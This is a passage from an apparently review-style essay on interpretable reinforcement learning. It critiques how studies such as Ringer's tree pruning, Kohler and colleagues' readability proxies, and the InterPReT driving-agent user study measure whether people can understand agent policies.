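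A reader who makes a mistake in 2% of operations would correctly trace a path of three tests 94% of the time and a path of twelve tests 78% of the time, although a full tree twelve tests deep is far too large to grasp as a whole. To test understanding of the whole policy, researchers could take the tree away before asking for predictions, or ask whether the agent ever brakes when the road ahead is clear.

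One reply to the objection is to let the data limit the tree's size, as Pace and colleagues did. Their trees for the Alzheimer's scans had an average depth of 3.3, which fell to 2.4 when they halved the data. Each tree is short, but a reader who wants the whole policy still needs a separate tree for each patient history.

Ringer (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, accepts that trees extracted from networks are often too large for people to understand reliably. To address this, Ringer simplifies the tree one edit at a time, runs the edited policy, and keeps the edit only if a statistical test indicates that performance has not worsened unacceptably. As with the early flight clones, an edit could remove a habit that has no effect on performance.

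### Measuring readability without readers

Experiments with people are expensive, and many researchers describe policies as readable without running one. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), for example, presents programs that choose between rules for scheduling jobs. One program selects a rule called MWR if

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0.

Anybody could do this calculation, but understanding the decision requires knowing what five abbreviations mean and how the quantities vary together. The study leaves experiments with people to future work.

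Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, propose two measurements that could stand in for human readers: the time a computer takes to choose one action and the size of the policy in bytes. The time represents the effort of working out a single decision, and the size represents the effort of reading the whole policy. They also use this distinction to reply to the objection about deep trees, which can be quick to use but long to read.

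To make the measurements comparable, each policy is "unfolded" into a plain Python program in which every operation is written out in sequence. Otherwise, a large network could seem simple because one line of code calls a fast library. Before unfolding, the measurements were almost the same for large and small models of the same kind, which contradicts earlier evidence that people find some sizes of tree more interpretable than others.

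Kohler and colleagues imitated trained networks with about 40,000 smaller policies: ordinary trees, trees whose tests combine several features, linear formulas and small networks. When they measured readability by running time, trees were more readable than networks, as earlier user studies had found. Networks could be more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters when the measure was size, which fits Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to understand than a deep tree.

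This agreement only weakly supports the measurements. The two can rank the same models in opposite orders, and earlier work supports both rankings, so one or the other was likely to match. Nobody tested whether people predict actions better from policies that run faster. A computer multiplies by 30.830 almost as quickly as it compares two numbers, but a person takes longer to multiply. Neither measurement depends on whether the variables mean anything to the reader, and nor does Halstead effort.

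The study is more informative about whether readable policies perform worse. On simple control tasks, the smaller policies almost always matched the networks they imitated. On simulated robots and Atari games, they fell well short on average, with exceptions. In a lunar landing task, policies could become more readable up to a point without losing reward, and the best compromise was a small network. In Pong, the best compromise was a tree, and only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game. None of the smaller policies solved Seaquest, a game with 180 numbers in its state.

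These results concern rewards, so they leave open whether the successful small policies choose the same actions as the original networks.

### Teaching an agent and reading its strategy

In *InterPReT*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) studied readers who had helped to create the policy. They asked 34 people, most with little or no experience of developing AI, to teach an agent to drive in a racing game. Half gave only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. The other half could also give instructions, such as "slow down before turns". A language model turned the instructions into a program with adjustable numbers, and the demonstrations determined those numbers. These participants could also read an English summary of the agent's strategy.

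Most of the results concern robustness. The two groups' agents drove about equally fast on the training track, but the instructed agents needed 44% less demonstration data. They were also significantly faster on new tracks, from awkward starting positions, and when the researchers added random errors to the controls. An agent can drive more reliably for many reasons, so these results don't show that its teacher understood it.

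Participants' expectations are closer to a test of understanding. Those who gave instructions had a significantly higher opinion of their agent's driving on the training track. Their agents were better on new tracks, but their expectations for those tracks, which averaged 4.5, did not differ significantly from the other group's average of 3.9. Zhu and colleagues conclude that users could not identify what allowed their agents to generalise. But with only 17 people in each group and widely varying answers, the study would probably have missed a real difference of one point.

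Some participants did use the summary. One read that the agent drove slowly when a sharp corner, marked "border=1", was close. The participant then told the agent to accelerate if the road was straight or the corner was not sharp, "border<0.4", and the new program included that condition. This participant had learned enough about the agent's strategy to change it deliberately. The example is promising, but Zhu and colleagues did not measure how often people could make such changes or whether they could predict the results.

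The summary also leaves out part of the policy, because the language model writes the summary while designing the program, before the demonstrations determine most of the numbers. If someone says "go fast" but drives slowly in the demonstrations, the agent treats that slow speed as fast. A reader of the summary would know that the agent aims to go fast, but would have to watch it drive to find out what "fast" means.
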